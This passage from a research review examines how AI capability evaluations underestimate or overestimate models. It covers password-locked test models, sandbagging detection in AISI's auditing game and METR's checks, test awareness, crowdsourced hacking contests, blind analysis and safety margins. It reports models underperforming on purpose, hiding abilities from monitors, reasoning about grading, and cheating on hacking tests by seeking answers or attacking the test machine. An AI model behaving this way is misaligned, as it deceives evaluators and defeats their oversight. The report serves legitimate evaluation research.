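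UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* has the same limitation. It introduces optstop, a tool that ends sampling when the estimate is precise enough or its interval has stopped changing, and requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time. This helps a team avoid unnecessary repetitions, but it doesn't help the team decide whether to try another scaffold.

### Cost, access and cheaper versions

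METR designed its example protocol for a small team with about a month and less than $2 million per evaluation. A developer that ran ten evaluations a year would spend up to $20 million, and METR thought that much more than this could become a significant expense for the smallest frontier developers. Most universities and independent groups could not afford it. Much of the work is manual because someone has to read and classify the failed runs. METR acknowledges that misclassifying them can make the final estimate too low or too high.

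Outside evaluators also need things that only the developer can provide. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI asks developers for access to fine-tuning, a way to switch off safeguards, enough time for testing, and discussions with the staff who know the model best. It also asks for the company's own test results to use for calibration. Comparing results can reveal a faulty set-up, and the Network recommends a similar comparison to detect a model that a provider is running in a degraded form. But a match is reassuring only if the company's own elicitation was good. For example, an outside team that matched Anthropic's low score for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AI research tasks would have repeated the underestimate.

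A team with limited resources can drop fine-tuning first. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends that AI companies give the model suitable tools, allow many attempts where appropriate to the threat, and read transcripts to find and fix spurious failures. It treats further training on similar tasks as a bonus. Dropping fine-tuning first makes sense for a released model that its developer has already trained to act as an agent, since METR's extra work on such a model added only 8 points. It would be a poor choice for a raw model or one that often refuses.

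Teams can also run fewer repetitions. In AISI's tests on public benchmarks such as MATH and GPQA Diamond, the tool optstop avoided 57% to 97% of the planned runs without affecting the score estimates. A team that had planned only a few runs, as is likely when each is long and expensive, would save less. The Network says it is still an open question whether evaluations that use less computation count as good practice, and which steps a team with little money should prioritize.

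The evidence from GPT-4o suggests keeping the transcript reading, even if the team can read only a sample. Half of the failures there looked easy to fix, and the total score alone would have revealed none of them. Keeping a separate test set takes little extra work when enough tasks already exist. A team could also run the whole test with a moderate token limit, then use a much larger limit to repeat only the attempts that ran out of tokens, since the limit might have caused those failures.

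## How can evaluators check that their elicitation worked?

A team can follow every step of a good protocol and still not know whether a low score means the model lacks the ability or the evaluation failed to elicit it, because many failed runs show only an ordinary wrong answer.

Evaluators can check their elicitation methods on a model that researchers know has an ability it doesn't normally show, just as a laboratory checks a scale by weighing an object of known mass. If the methods can't find that ability, they could miss others too.

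Such test models also let evaluators estimate how often a test misses an ability that is present, a rate Barnett and Thiergart doubt anyone can find. Suppose a team tries its methods on 20 test models with hidden abilities and succeeds with all 20. If the methods missed 14% of such abilities, they would succeed with all 20 only about 5% of the time (0.86 to the twentieth power), so the team can be fairly confident that its miss rate is below 14%. At a 14% miss rate, a new model that had a 50% chance of having an ability before the test would still have about a 12% chance after failing it. But the calculation applies to real models only if their hidden abilities are as easy to find as the ones researchers planted.

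### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, created test models of this kind. A password-locked model performs well when its prompt contains a particular password and otherwise imitates a much weaker model. The researchers can measure its full ability by supplying the password, then see how much of that ability other methods recover without it:

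share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after elicitation, the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues mostly used models with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were writing programs, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers.

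On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer carries less information than a whole program. Training on one branch of mathematics also recovered hidden performance in the others.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the number. Locked models trained on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their scores with the password, regardless of the number of answers. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which looked for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A new model trained to imitate its predecessor may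 perform more like its predecessor, so its score can be too low even if the evaluators have no expectations about the result.

Evaluators who have no good demonstrations can reward the model for correct answers instead. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and code explanation. It worked poorly in mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, a model so weak that it produced almost no correct answers to reward. Evaluators would face the same difficulty with a model whose hidden abilities exceeded those of anyone who could write demonstrations.

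### Harder test models

Success on a test model is weak evidence that an elicitation method works well if almost any method would succeed. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) therefore used password-locked models that were harder to unlock. It compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability. An outside team that could only send prompts would have concluded that the ability was absent.

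Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues built a more resistant test model in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026). When asked to find security flaws in short pieces of code, the model reported the types that a weaker AI system could also find and withheld the harder types. The table shows how often several models reported the harder flaws.

| Model | Simple request | One solved example | Ten rounds of questioning |
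|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, nothing hidden | 71.2% | 81.0% | 76.5% |
| Password-locked version | 0.7% | 13.7% | 39.2% |
| New test model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the password, the locked version performed almost exactly as well as the original model. By the formula above, one solved example recovered about 18% of the hidden ability, and ten rounds of questioning recovered about 55%. A team that gave up after a few prompts would have missed most of it. With the new model, even persistent questioning found nothing. Moderate amounts of training-based elicitation also failed, but larger amounts worked.

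Elicitation by training can damage the ability it is supposed to reveal. After Finke and colleagues fine-tuned the password-locked version on a weaker model's replies to everyday requests, it reported 31.4% of the hard flaws. The same training reduced the original, unlocked model's result from 71.2% to 32.0%, so the locked version had recovered nearly all the ability that the training left intact. An evaluator testing a real model has no unlocked copy for comparison and might take the 31.4% as the model's full ability.

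In its private reasoning, the new model still identified the hard flaws about as often as the original model did. The evaluators in the experiment couldn't see that reasoning, but anyone who read it would have found the missing answers. Finke and colleagues expect that future models may work out such answers without writing them down.

### Abilities that nobody planted

Planted abilities may be easier to recover than ones that are hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models specifically to do well at each task when the password was present, which may have made good answers unusually easy to elicit. On two of the four tasks, even a little training on the weak model's answers slightly raised the score, which suggests that some of the abilities were only weakly hidden.

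They also compared small models locked from the start of training with models locked afterwards, on a simple number-sequence task. Unlocking the first group took two to four times as much data, though the total was still small. This makes it less likely that the main results came only from a superficial lock. They still consider their results more informative about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary elicitation failures, because in ordinary failures the good answer may be less readily available to the model.

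Password-locked models also test only whether a method can find abilities that the right prompt would bring out. They don't measure how much a debugger or a larger token budget would add, though differences in tools and token budgets caused some of the largest gaps in Project Naptime and in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

A team could check its scaffold in a similar way by running it on an old model that is known to reach a certain score. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo is still available, the team could see whether its scaffold brings the model close to the 0.71 that Project Naptime reached in a single attempt. A much lower score would show that the scaffold is weak. A similar score would be encouraging, but a newer model might need different tools.

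### When a model underperforms on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, can produce a low score even when the tools, prompts and budget are adequate. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that earlier experiments showed leading models can follow instructions to underperform on selected tests, and that some have underperformed strategically without being told to.

Developers could also cause hidden underperformance by accident. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) points out that training meant to remove dangerous knowledge may only conceal it. Training a model not to refuse openly could lead it to give poor answers without saying so.

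Awareness of being tested is a related cause of misleading scores. If a model responds differently to prompts that look like an evaluation, its score won't predict what it does for ordinary users. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to hide an ability, for example if it is more cautious when a prompt resembles a safety test. Awareness also makes strategic sandbagging easier, since a model that can't recognise tests would have to underperform all the time.

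Neuropsychologists have long had a way to detect patients who fake memory problems. Someone who knows none of the answers on a multiple-choice test should score at about chance, so someone who scores well below chance must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives an average of 25 correct answers and would produce a score of 12 or lower only about once in a thousand tests.

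This check didn't transfer well to small language models. When experimenters told the models to underperform, the models didn't avoid the correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, instead favoured particular answer positions. A model that always picks option C will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread across four options, which looks like guessing. Evaluators can look for lopsided answer patterns, but the paper warns that a more sophisticated model could imitate both the accuracy and the answer pattern of a model that lacks the ability. The below-chance check would also miss a model that lowered its score from 90% to 50%.

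### AISI's auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, working at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested whether evaluators could identify which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless they received a password. The other three were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd behaviors that might look suspicious and disguised the third as a larger model. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training them, then another 80 in which it could train them.

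| Model | What it was | Verdict without training | Verdict with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | Wrong | Right |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | Right | Wrong |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | Wrong | Wrong |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switched languages | Wrong | Right |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | Wrong | Wrong |

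The blue team got one of the five right at first, and two once it could train the models. In its first report, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model. The blue team may have overstated its confidence, since the game's rules rewarded strong predictions.

Expectations can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model's capabilities, as happened with Yew. Yew was a copy of a small model that the blue team already had as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing, so its low scores were accurate. But the team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious and gave a 95% probability that the model was sandbagging.

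Prompting was a poor way to tell sandbagging models from benign ones. The blue team looked for prompts that raised a score by a surprising amount, reasoning that a sandbagger was hiding ability that a prompt could reveal. But benign models often improved as much as the sandbaggers or more, sometimes with prompts that had nothing to do with the task. Different models also responded to different prompts, so comparisons with the trusted reference model didn't help.

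The blue team had more success with probes, simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes correctly gave Cedar high scores across many tests, but double negatives also triggered them in Baobab and Oak, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites later evidence that such probes behave differently from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

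Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task worked best. It raised Cedar's scores above those it got with the password, and the blue team correctly changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so the larger gain would have overstated how much of Oak's ability was hidden.

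Benign models sometimes improved too. Training on one demonstration raised Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points, which kept the blue team suspicious of the model. Most models scored nearly 100% at noughts and crosses after training, because the computer opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves from the demonstration.

These side effects matter less to an evaluator measuring what a model can do than to one checking whether it was sandbagging. A 10-point gain counts toward a capability estimate whether the model had hidden the ability or just needed an example, as long as the example doesn't give away the answers. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test task to remove any sandbagging, even though they can't yet detect it reliably. Training on different tasks could miss a model that underperformed only on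 some tasks, and training against refusals didn't help.

The results come from one blue team and a few models, so they don't provide a reliable detection rate. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag in pursuit of a goal. Detection might be easier in real cases, though, if a model wrote out its plan to underperform. The red team's models produced no such reasoning because they had been trained directly to underperform.

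### METR's checks on GPT-5 and later models

METR looked for written plans of this kind when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI monitor's review of the model's reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. OpenAI also answered a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model, and METR reported that the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading.

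METR described these checks in more detail that November, when it used them on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its staff read 30 transcripts with visible reasoning and ran the monitor on 51 more. The monitor flagged seven for sandbagging, and staff judged all seven to be false alarms. METR had previously tested the monitor on artificial examples of sandbagging, and it caught 79% of them. This test uses the same principle as password-locked models, since METR knew the correct answer for each example.

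Finding no examples in a sample this small is weak evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging. Only 31 of the transcripts came from RE-Bench, the AI research tasks that form part of METR's time-horizon measurements. If a model reasoned about sandbagging in 5% of such runs, there would be about a 20% chance that none of the 31 transcripts contained an example, and a higher chance that the monitor found none, since it could miss some cases. METR acknowledged that it had no "great way to rule this out" and that it might not have found direct evidence even if sandbagging was happening.

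OpenAI also told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It said it had shared any elicitation methods it knew would drastically improve performance. An outside evaluator has almost no other way to learn these things, but METR did not independently verify OpenAI's claims.

METR gave more weight to how well GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results matched expectations. Its time horizon was about 2 hours and 40 minutes, compared with 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, in line with the existing trend, other benchmarks and OpenAI's own predictions. METR also considered the model too unreliable to carry out sophisticated deception. This is reasonable evidence against a large hidden jump in ability. But a fault that affected every model in the trend wouldn't show up in this comparison, and a model that had information about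 the trend could deliberately score in line with it.

By June 2026, the signs of test awareness were stronger. METR (2026) observed that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of being tested and reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR could become more concerned if later models showed far fewer warning signs, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. It says outside evaluators can't check for this in a conventional test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

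Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, raised the same difficulty when GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned less often that it was being tested. Apollo cautioned that the model could be less aware of tests or could show its awareness less visibly. Forkast, which reported the warning, favours the second explanation because Sol reasoned about its grading criteria more often than its predecessor at matched reasoning effort. That evidence is inconclusive, since evaluators could see the reasoning about grading.

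## Do red-teaming and independent testing weaken the pull of earlier scores?

A team that knows the previous model's score may keep the old settings, keep tasks that have become too easy, or stop work once the new score looks right. Outsiders and people who don't know the old score are less likely to make these mistakes. In AI evaluation, attempts by outsiders and reruns under new settings have changed scores substantially. The evidence that it helps to hide old scores or argue against them comes almost entirely from other fields.

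### Giving a team a score to beat

Red-teaming for ability means asking people to show that a model can do more than others believe. It mainly keeps evaluators from stopping testing too early. A team trying to confirm a prediction can stop once the score matches it, but a red team still has to beat the reported score.

Whether a red team weakens the pull of an earlier score depends on the goal it is given. In the invented series from earlier, a model's score rose from 35% to 49% after two repairs, to 61% with a debugger and finally to 69%. The team that expected 48% stopped at 49%. A red team told to beat 49% could stop at 61%, so the old score would still determine where the work ended. Paying the red team for every extra point would give it a reason to continue to 69%, but also a reason to report lucky results, so someone else should run its best set-up on fresh tasks.

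Nobody appears to have tested this by giving similar teams the same model and different goals. Project Naptime and Palisade beat published scores by wide margins, but they chose scores that already looked too low.

Red-teamers can also anchor on known weaknesses. If the last model failed because it lost track of long tasks, a red team may spend its time on memory tools for the new model and never try giving it a debugger. A developer could guard against this by giving one group the list of past failures and another group only the model and the tasks.

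An early conclusion can also discourage further work. In 2025, a team at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer. The team first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), further analysis led to an attack that combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent and worked about half the time.

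CAISI was testing safeguards, which means trying to get past a product's protections, rather than measuring ability. Evaluators who want to measure ability should switch off any protections that make the model refuse, because a refusal may look like incompetence. Whether a clever prompt gets past the protections doesn't show how good an exploit the model can write. Evaluators can therefore learn little from months of safeguards red-teaming about whether an ability score is too low.

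### Opening the test to competitors

Palisade Research has tried having outsiders do the elicitation. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in March 2025 that AI agents could enter alongside human teams. The first, AI vs. Humans, had 20 challenges, 403 registered teams and a prize pool of $7,500. The second, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges and 8,129 human teams. The table shows how many challenges each agent solved.

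| Agent | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| CAI | 19 | 20 |
| Palisade's Claude Code | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | 14 | Did not enter |
| Palisade's React&Plan | 14 | 2 |
| Palisade's Aider | Did not enter | 3 |

Palisade had set the difficulty of the first competition using an earlier result. It tested React&Plan, the agent it had built for InterCode-CTF, on older tasks and aimed for challenges that the agent would solve about half the time. React&Plan solved 70% of the competition's challenges, and four other agents solved 95%. The contest was much easier for AI than the organisers had expected, and too easy to show which of the best agents was strongest.

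More effort didn't always help. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their scaffold and Imperturbable's creator spent 17, but both agents solved 19 challenges. Palisade's second entry, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with a prompt for hacking contests, also solved 19. Palisade could therefore have found most of the missing ability by trying one more scaffold itself.

The second competition is stronger evidence for involving outsiders. About two-thirds of its challenges required an agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade's scaffold couldn't do. If Palisade had been the only AI entrant, the best AI result would have been 5 of 62 challenges, or 8%, but CAI solved 32%. Some of the gap may come from differences in the underlying models, but Palisade attributes its poor results to the scaffold.

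Crowdsourcing blocks two of the ways earlier scores can lead to underestimates, because entrants bring their own settings and have no reason to stop at the score the organiser expects. It doesn't stop the organiser from choosing tasks that are too easy, and its results depend on who enters. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, expecting them to want the publicity, but none accepted. The start-up that makes CAI came forward on its own. Only two AI teams entered the second competition, one of them Palisade, so a low score there could easily have been due to a lack of strong entrants.

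An open contest is also a poor fit for unreleased models or for biology tasks whose solutions would be dangerous to share. Selected outside testers could work on these confidentially. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that third parties have reportedly used scaffolds to reveal greater hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured.

### What outside evaluators need from a developer

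Outside evaluators "can think of new ways to probe AI systems" (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026), but they need enough time and access to try them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that external evaluators often get limited model access, information and time. An outsider who can only send prompts, with a tight token limit, may repeat the developer's underestimate and appear to confirm it.

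In September 2026, several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results of such access are useful. Their usefulness for capability scores depends partly on what the evaluators study. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards, according to a company statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). METR will run its own elicitation experiments, but to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. This work could be valuable, but it may not correct any capability scores.

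The terms also fall short of what METR had asked for. In October, METR wrote that evaluators of unreleased models would ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists resources that assessors may get, depending on the needs of each evaluation, including saved versions of models, source code, training data and discussions with researchers.

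Talking to staff is useful because employees know which methods the company never got round to trying. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said employees help assessors find their blind spots. It seemed to her that only two of the four organisations were allowed to talk to employees.

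But the same conversations can pass on the company's expectations. If an engineer mentions that the model scored 45%, an outside team that gets 46% may conclude that its work is done. Outsiders could instead ask for the tools, the model and a list of untried methods at the start, and for the company's scores only after recording their own. They could then still calibrate against the company's results, as AISI recommends.

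Evaluators must also be free to publish a higher estimate than the developer's. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the industry group AI Evaluator Forum, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them report disagreements with each other and with the company's employees. If everyone has to agree on one estimate before publication, the highest may be left out.

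### How physicists hide the answer from themselves

Physicists have long worried about ending the search for errors too early. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes a researcher whose result disagrees with the accepted value. The researcher looks for a bug, probably finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. The researcher then stops looking, even if serious errors remain.

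A blind analysis prevents this by hiding the answer until the work is finished. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* gives an early example. The physicist Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of an electron's charge to its mass, and his result depended on an angle in his apparatus. He asked his machinist to choose an angle of roughly 340 degrees, and measured it precisely only when he was ready to publish. Until then he couldn't tell whether a correction was moving his result towards the accepted value.

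A later experiment, KTeV, did the same thing in software. Its fitting program displayed

hidden result = ±(true result) + C

where a random process chose both the sign and the constant C, and nobody on the team knew either. The physicists could see that a change had moved the result, but not whether it was moving towards the expected value. KTeV revealed the answer one week before announcing it.

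In 2015, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for other sciences to adopt blind analysis. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that researchers may keep analysing the data after seeing the answer, but they must label that work "post-blind", which makes it less credible.

It is hard to show how much bias blinding removes. Roodman cites a set of particle lifetime measurements that agreed suspiciously well. By chance, they would have agreed less closely 98.5% of the time, but this doesn't identify which measurement was biased. Golub (2023) argues in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* that there is surprisingly little evidence of such bias in physics. Large shifts in accepted values tended to coincide with much more accurate methods, so better equipment could explain them. He also thinks blinding makes unknown errors harder to find, and points out that KTeV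 had to reveal the hidden sign early to study its errors properly.

One of Golub's own examples seems to support the other side. The physicist B. Richter recalled a search for a rare decay of a particle called the pion. An earlier experiment had indicated that it happened at most about once in a million decays, so the team concentrated on removing background noise. Then they heard that another laboratory had seen it about once in ten thousand decays. Richter changed a setting and "the signal was right there". Golub presents this as a case in which blinding got in the way, but by Richter's account the earlier limit had misled the team. An AI team could make the same mistake if an old score of nearly zero led it to focus on ruling out false successes.

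### A blind capability test, step by step

Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* explains that blinding needs two parties, one to hide the result and another to design the analysis. In an AI evaluation, a coordinator who knows the old scores could work with an elicitation team that doesn't.

1. Before testing, they agree on the token budget, the kinds of change to try, how to count runs that fail because of bugs, and a rule for stopping, such as a plateau across several kinds of change.
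2. The coordinator withholds the previous model's score and any forecast based on it. While the team works on the practice tasks, the coordinator adds a hidden constant to every score the team sees.
3. The team improves the set-up until the stopping rule applies.
4. Each member privately writes down the score they expect on the final test and how much they think another month of work would add.
5. Reviewers criticise the set-up, and the team makes any changes, while the scores are still hidden.
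6. The coordinator runs the final test and reveals the old and new scores together.

The hidden constant keeps the team from stopping early because a score matches expectations, but it preserves the differences between scores that a plateau rule needs. Suppose the constant is −17. The true scores in the earlier series (35, 44, 49, 61, 68, 69 and 69) would appear as 18, 27, 32, 44, 51, 52 and 52. The team can still see that the debugger added 12 points and that the last two changes added almost nothing, but not that the third score was close to the expected 48%. KTeV's method could also flip the sign of the result, but the coordinator shouldn't do this because the team has to know which changes helped.

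Private estimates keep the first person to speak from anchoring everyone else. If three evaluators write 50%, 66% and 70%, the team knows that it disagrees, whereas an open discussion might have settled near 50%. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) similarly recommends that groups analysing the same data decide how to present a joint result before they see the separate numbers.

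Physicists who use blind analysis normally agree to accept whatever result appears when they lift the blind. An AI team should be more willing to keep improving its elicitation after seeing a score, because a higher score on fresh tasks is evidence of ability even if the improvement came late. The team should still report both scores and say which came first.

Reading transcripts is the biggest obstacle to blinding. Golub quotes two advocates of blinding who concede that none of their techniques work when people pick out signals by inspecting events one at a time. Elicitation depends on that kind of inspection, and a team that reads every run can count the successes. The coordinator could limit the problem by giving the team only a random sample of failed practice runs, although the team might then miss rare faults.

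Hiding the old score is also hard when the developer has published it. The coordinator would have to choose people who hadn't seen it, or use new tasks on which the old model has no public score. Somebody also has to notice if the hidden score is dangerously high, or so low that the test is probably broken. MacCoun's answer to a similar worry about clinical trials was a separate monitoring team that sees the results while the analysts remain blind. The coordinator could do this job.

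Blinding takes longer, and its effect on AI evaluation teams is unknown. *Blinding to Remove Biases in Science and Society* (MacCoun, 2020) reviews tests of blinding in data analysis, peer review and hiring. The closest measurement in AI used GPT-4.1 as an automated judge. Hiding an older model's labels from GPT-4.1 nearly doubled the share of that model's mistakes that it corrected, but this judging task was much simpler than elicitation.

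### Arguing against the old score

When everyone already knows the old score, a team can try to "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons that score might be wrong. The laboratory evidence for this is fairly good. Both the experiment that Chapman and Johnson reviewed and the later preregistered one found that it reduces anchoring.

Before testing, an evaluator could complete the sentence "The last model's 40% might have been too low because..." Useful answers would name something the team can check, such as a token limit that ended a third of the runs. A general warning to be careful is less likely to help, just as telling GPT-4.1 to disregard an earlier score didn't undo the drop in the grades it gave.

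Asking why an old score might have been too low is meant to change how much weight people give it. This takes a few minutes, but nobody appears to have tested it experimentally with AI evaluators. A team should also ask why the score might have been too high, since arguing in only one direction could replace an underestimate with an overestimate.

### Rerunning older models

When the budget or scaffold changes, evaluators should rerun at least the previous model under the new conditions. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) treats the prompt format, settings and environment as part of what a test measures. Changing any of them changes the test, so comparing the new model's score with the old one no longer shows how far the new model has advanced.

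Rerunning earlier models with updated settings lets a team modernise its test and still compare those models with newer ones. This removes the main reason to keep outdated settings and corrects the baseline for the next forecast. AISI's cyber time horizons at two token limits show how much settings can affect results.

The cost of testing varies widely. AISI paid about $10 for an average cyber run with 50 million tokens. At that price, five attempts at each of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks would cost about $3,600 per model, and rerunning five older models would cost about $18,000. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at the maximum reasoning setting also cost about $18,000. These figures leave out staff time, which can cost more than the runs themselves when an old model needs changes to the scaffold or somebody has to read its failed runs.

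A team can save money by testing each model once with a large budget and using that run to approximate its scores at smaller budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues did. This is especially worth doing before a developer withdraws a model, because afterwards nobody outside the company can rerun it. A new scaffold still requires new runs, and a scaffold that suits the new model may put the old one at a disadvantage.

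Where reruns are too expensive, evaluators can at least report two results for the new model. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes that outside auditors test a model with both the company's preferred tools and a standard set-up, and publish both scores. The standard score continues the old series, and the score from the company's tools gives a better idea of what the model can do.

### How large should a safety margin be?

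A safety margin is an allowance for ability that the test may have missed. Suppose a developer has decided that a score of 60 on a hacking test requires stronger safeguards. The new model scores 45, and the developer allows 20 points for weak elicitation:

adjusted score = 45 + 20 = 65

The adjusted score of 65 is above the threshold of 60, so the developer should act as though the model had crossed it. With an allowance of 10 points, the adjusted score would be 55 and the model would pass. The verdict changes at an allowance of 15 points, so the choice of allowance matters as much as the test.

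A margin limits the harm when an old score has distorted a test, though it doesn't prevent the distortion. It works equally well whether the cause was anchoring, an old budget or a bug. The margin needs to be at least as large as the real gap, and past results give no clear guidance on how large to make it. METR's extra work on GPT-4 added 8 points, while Petrov and Volkov list cases in which later teams raised hacking scores by 52 to 95 points. A margin of 8 points would leave the model in the example below the threshold. A margin of 52 would put it at 97, and would put almost any model above the threshold.

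Those cases aren't a fair sample, and a gain in points from one starting score is hard to apply to another. Adding 20 points to a score of 45% slightly more than doubles the odds of success, while adding them to a score of 5% raises the odds more than sixfold.

Past gaps can also become anchors. An allowance of 10 points might have been generous for a model that gained little from larger budgets but far too small for a successor that gains a lot. A developer would do better to measure part of the gap on the new model, for example by giving a second team a month to beat the first team's score. If the second team added 12 points on fresh tasks, the developer would know that an allowance below 12 was too small, though it still wouldn't know what both teams had missed.

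### From a score to a claim about risk

Redwood Research explains where such a margin fits in a risk argument. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into company code each month. It then builds a similar test task, tries to get the model's best performance on it, and uses the result to estimate an upper limit on the real harm. Elicitation doesn't have to be perfect, because a margin can cover a small shortfall.

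How much underperformance is acceptable depends on the harm. Redwood warns that even slight underperformance may be unacceptable if one success among many tasks would be dangerous. If a model's true success rate on each of 20 independent tasks is 3% and the measured rate is 1%, the gap is 2 percentage points. But the chance of at least one success is 46%, compared with the 18% calculated from the measured rate.

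Redwood also distinguishes the danger that people will misuse a model from the danger that the model will behave differently once it is in use. A strong red team helps with the first because it can stand in for the attackers. It can adopt new methods as they become public, so it should remain a fair substitute for lone attackers. For the second, the developer has to list the ways the model might underperform in testing, such as refusing, sandbagging or imitating a less capable human, and show that each is unlikely or that training has removed it. Beating an old score doesn't show this, because the model could still be hiding part of its ability.

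Any such claim applies to fixed conditions, which is why Redwood recommends repeating the tests. How often the developer retests affects how much of the margin is left. If better scaffolds add 2 points a month and the developer retests every six months, improvements will use up 12 points of the 20-point margin before the next test, leaving 8 for whatever the first test missed. Retesting every three months would leave 14.

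## Can fuller elicitation make a system look too capable?

Better tools, larger budgets and repeated attempts can also make a model look more capable than it is. Sometimes a model passes a task without the ability the task was meant to test, because it cheated or had already seen the answer. Other times it solves the task legitimately, but under conditions that few users will match. The score then reflects the model's best performance fairly well but doesn't reliably predict how often it will succeed in ordinary use.

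### Cheating on hacking tests

In July 2026, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of how often models try to cheat on its capture-the-flag tasks. The analysis defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. Models searched the web for solutions, attacked the computer running the test, and probed the evaluation software to see if it would leak the answer.

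All five models in the analysis tried to cheat, although no prompt asked them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports attempts in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Each model made 475 runs, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. The figures include failed attempts. They are also lower bounds, because the AI monitor AISI used to find attempts may have missed some. More capable models didn't cheat more often, and AISI thinks the way developers train a model matters more.

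Fuller elicitation probably gives a model more opportunities to cheat, though AISI didn't test this. A model that can use a web browser to find documentation can also use it to find the answer. Longer runs also increase the risk. If a model had a 1% chance of starting to cheat in each million tokens, it would cheat in about 10% of runs of 10 million tokens and 39% of runs of 50 million.

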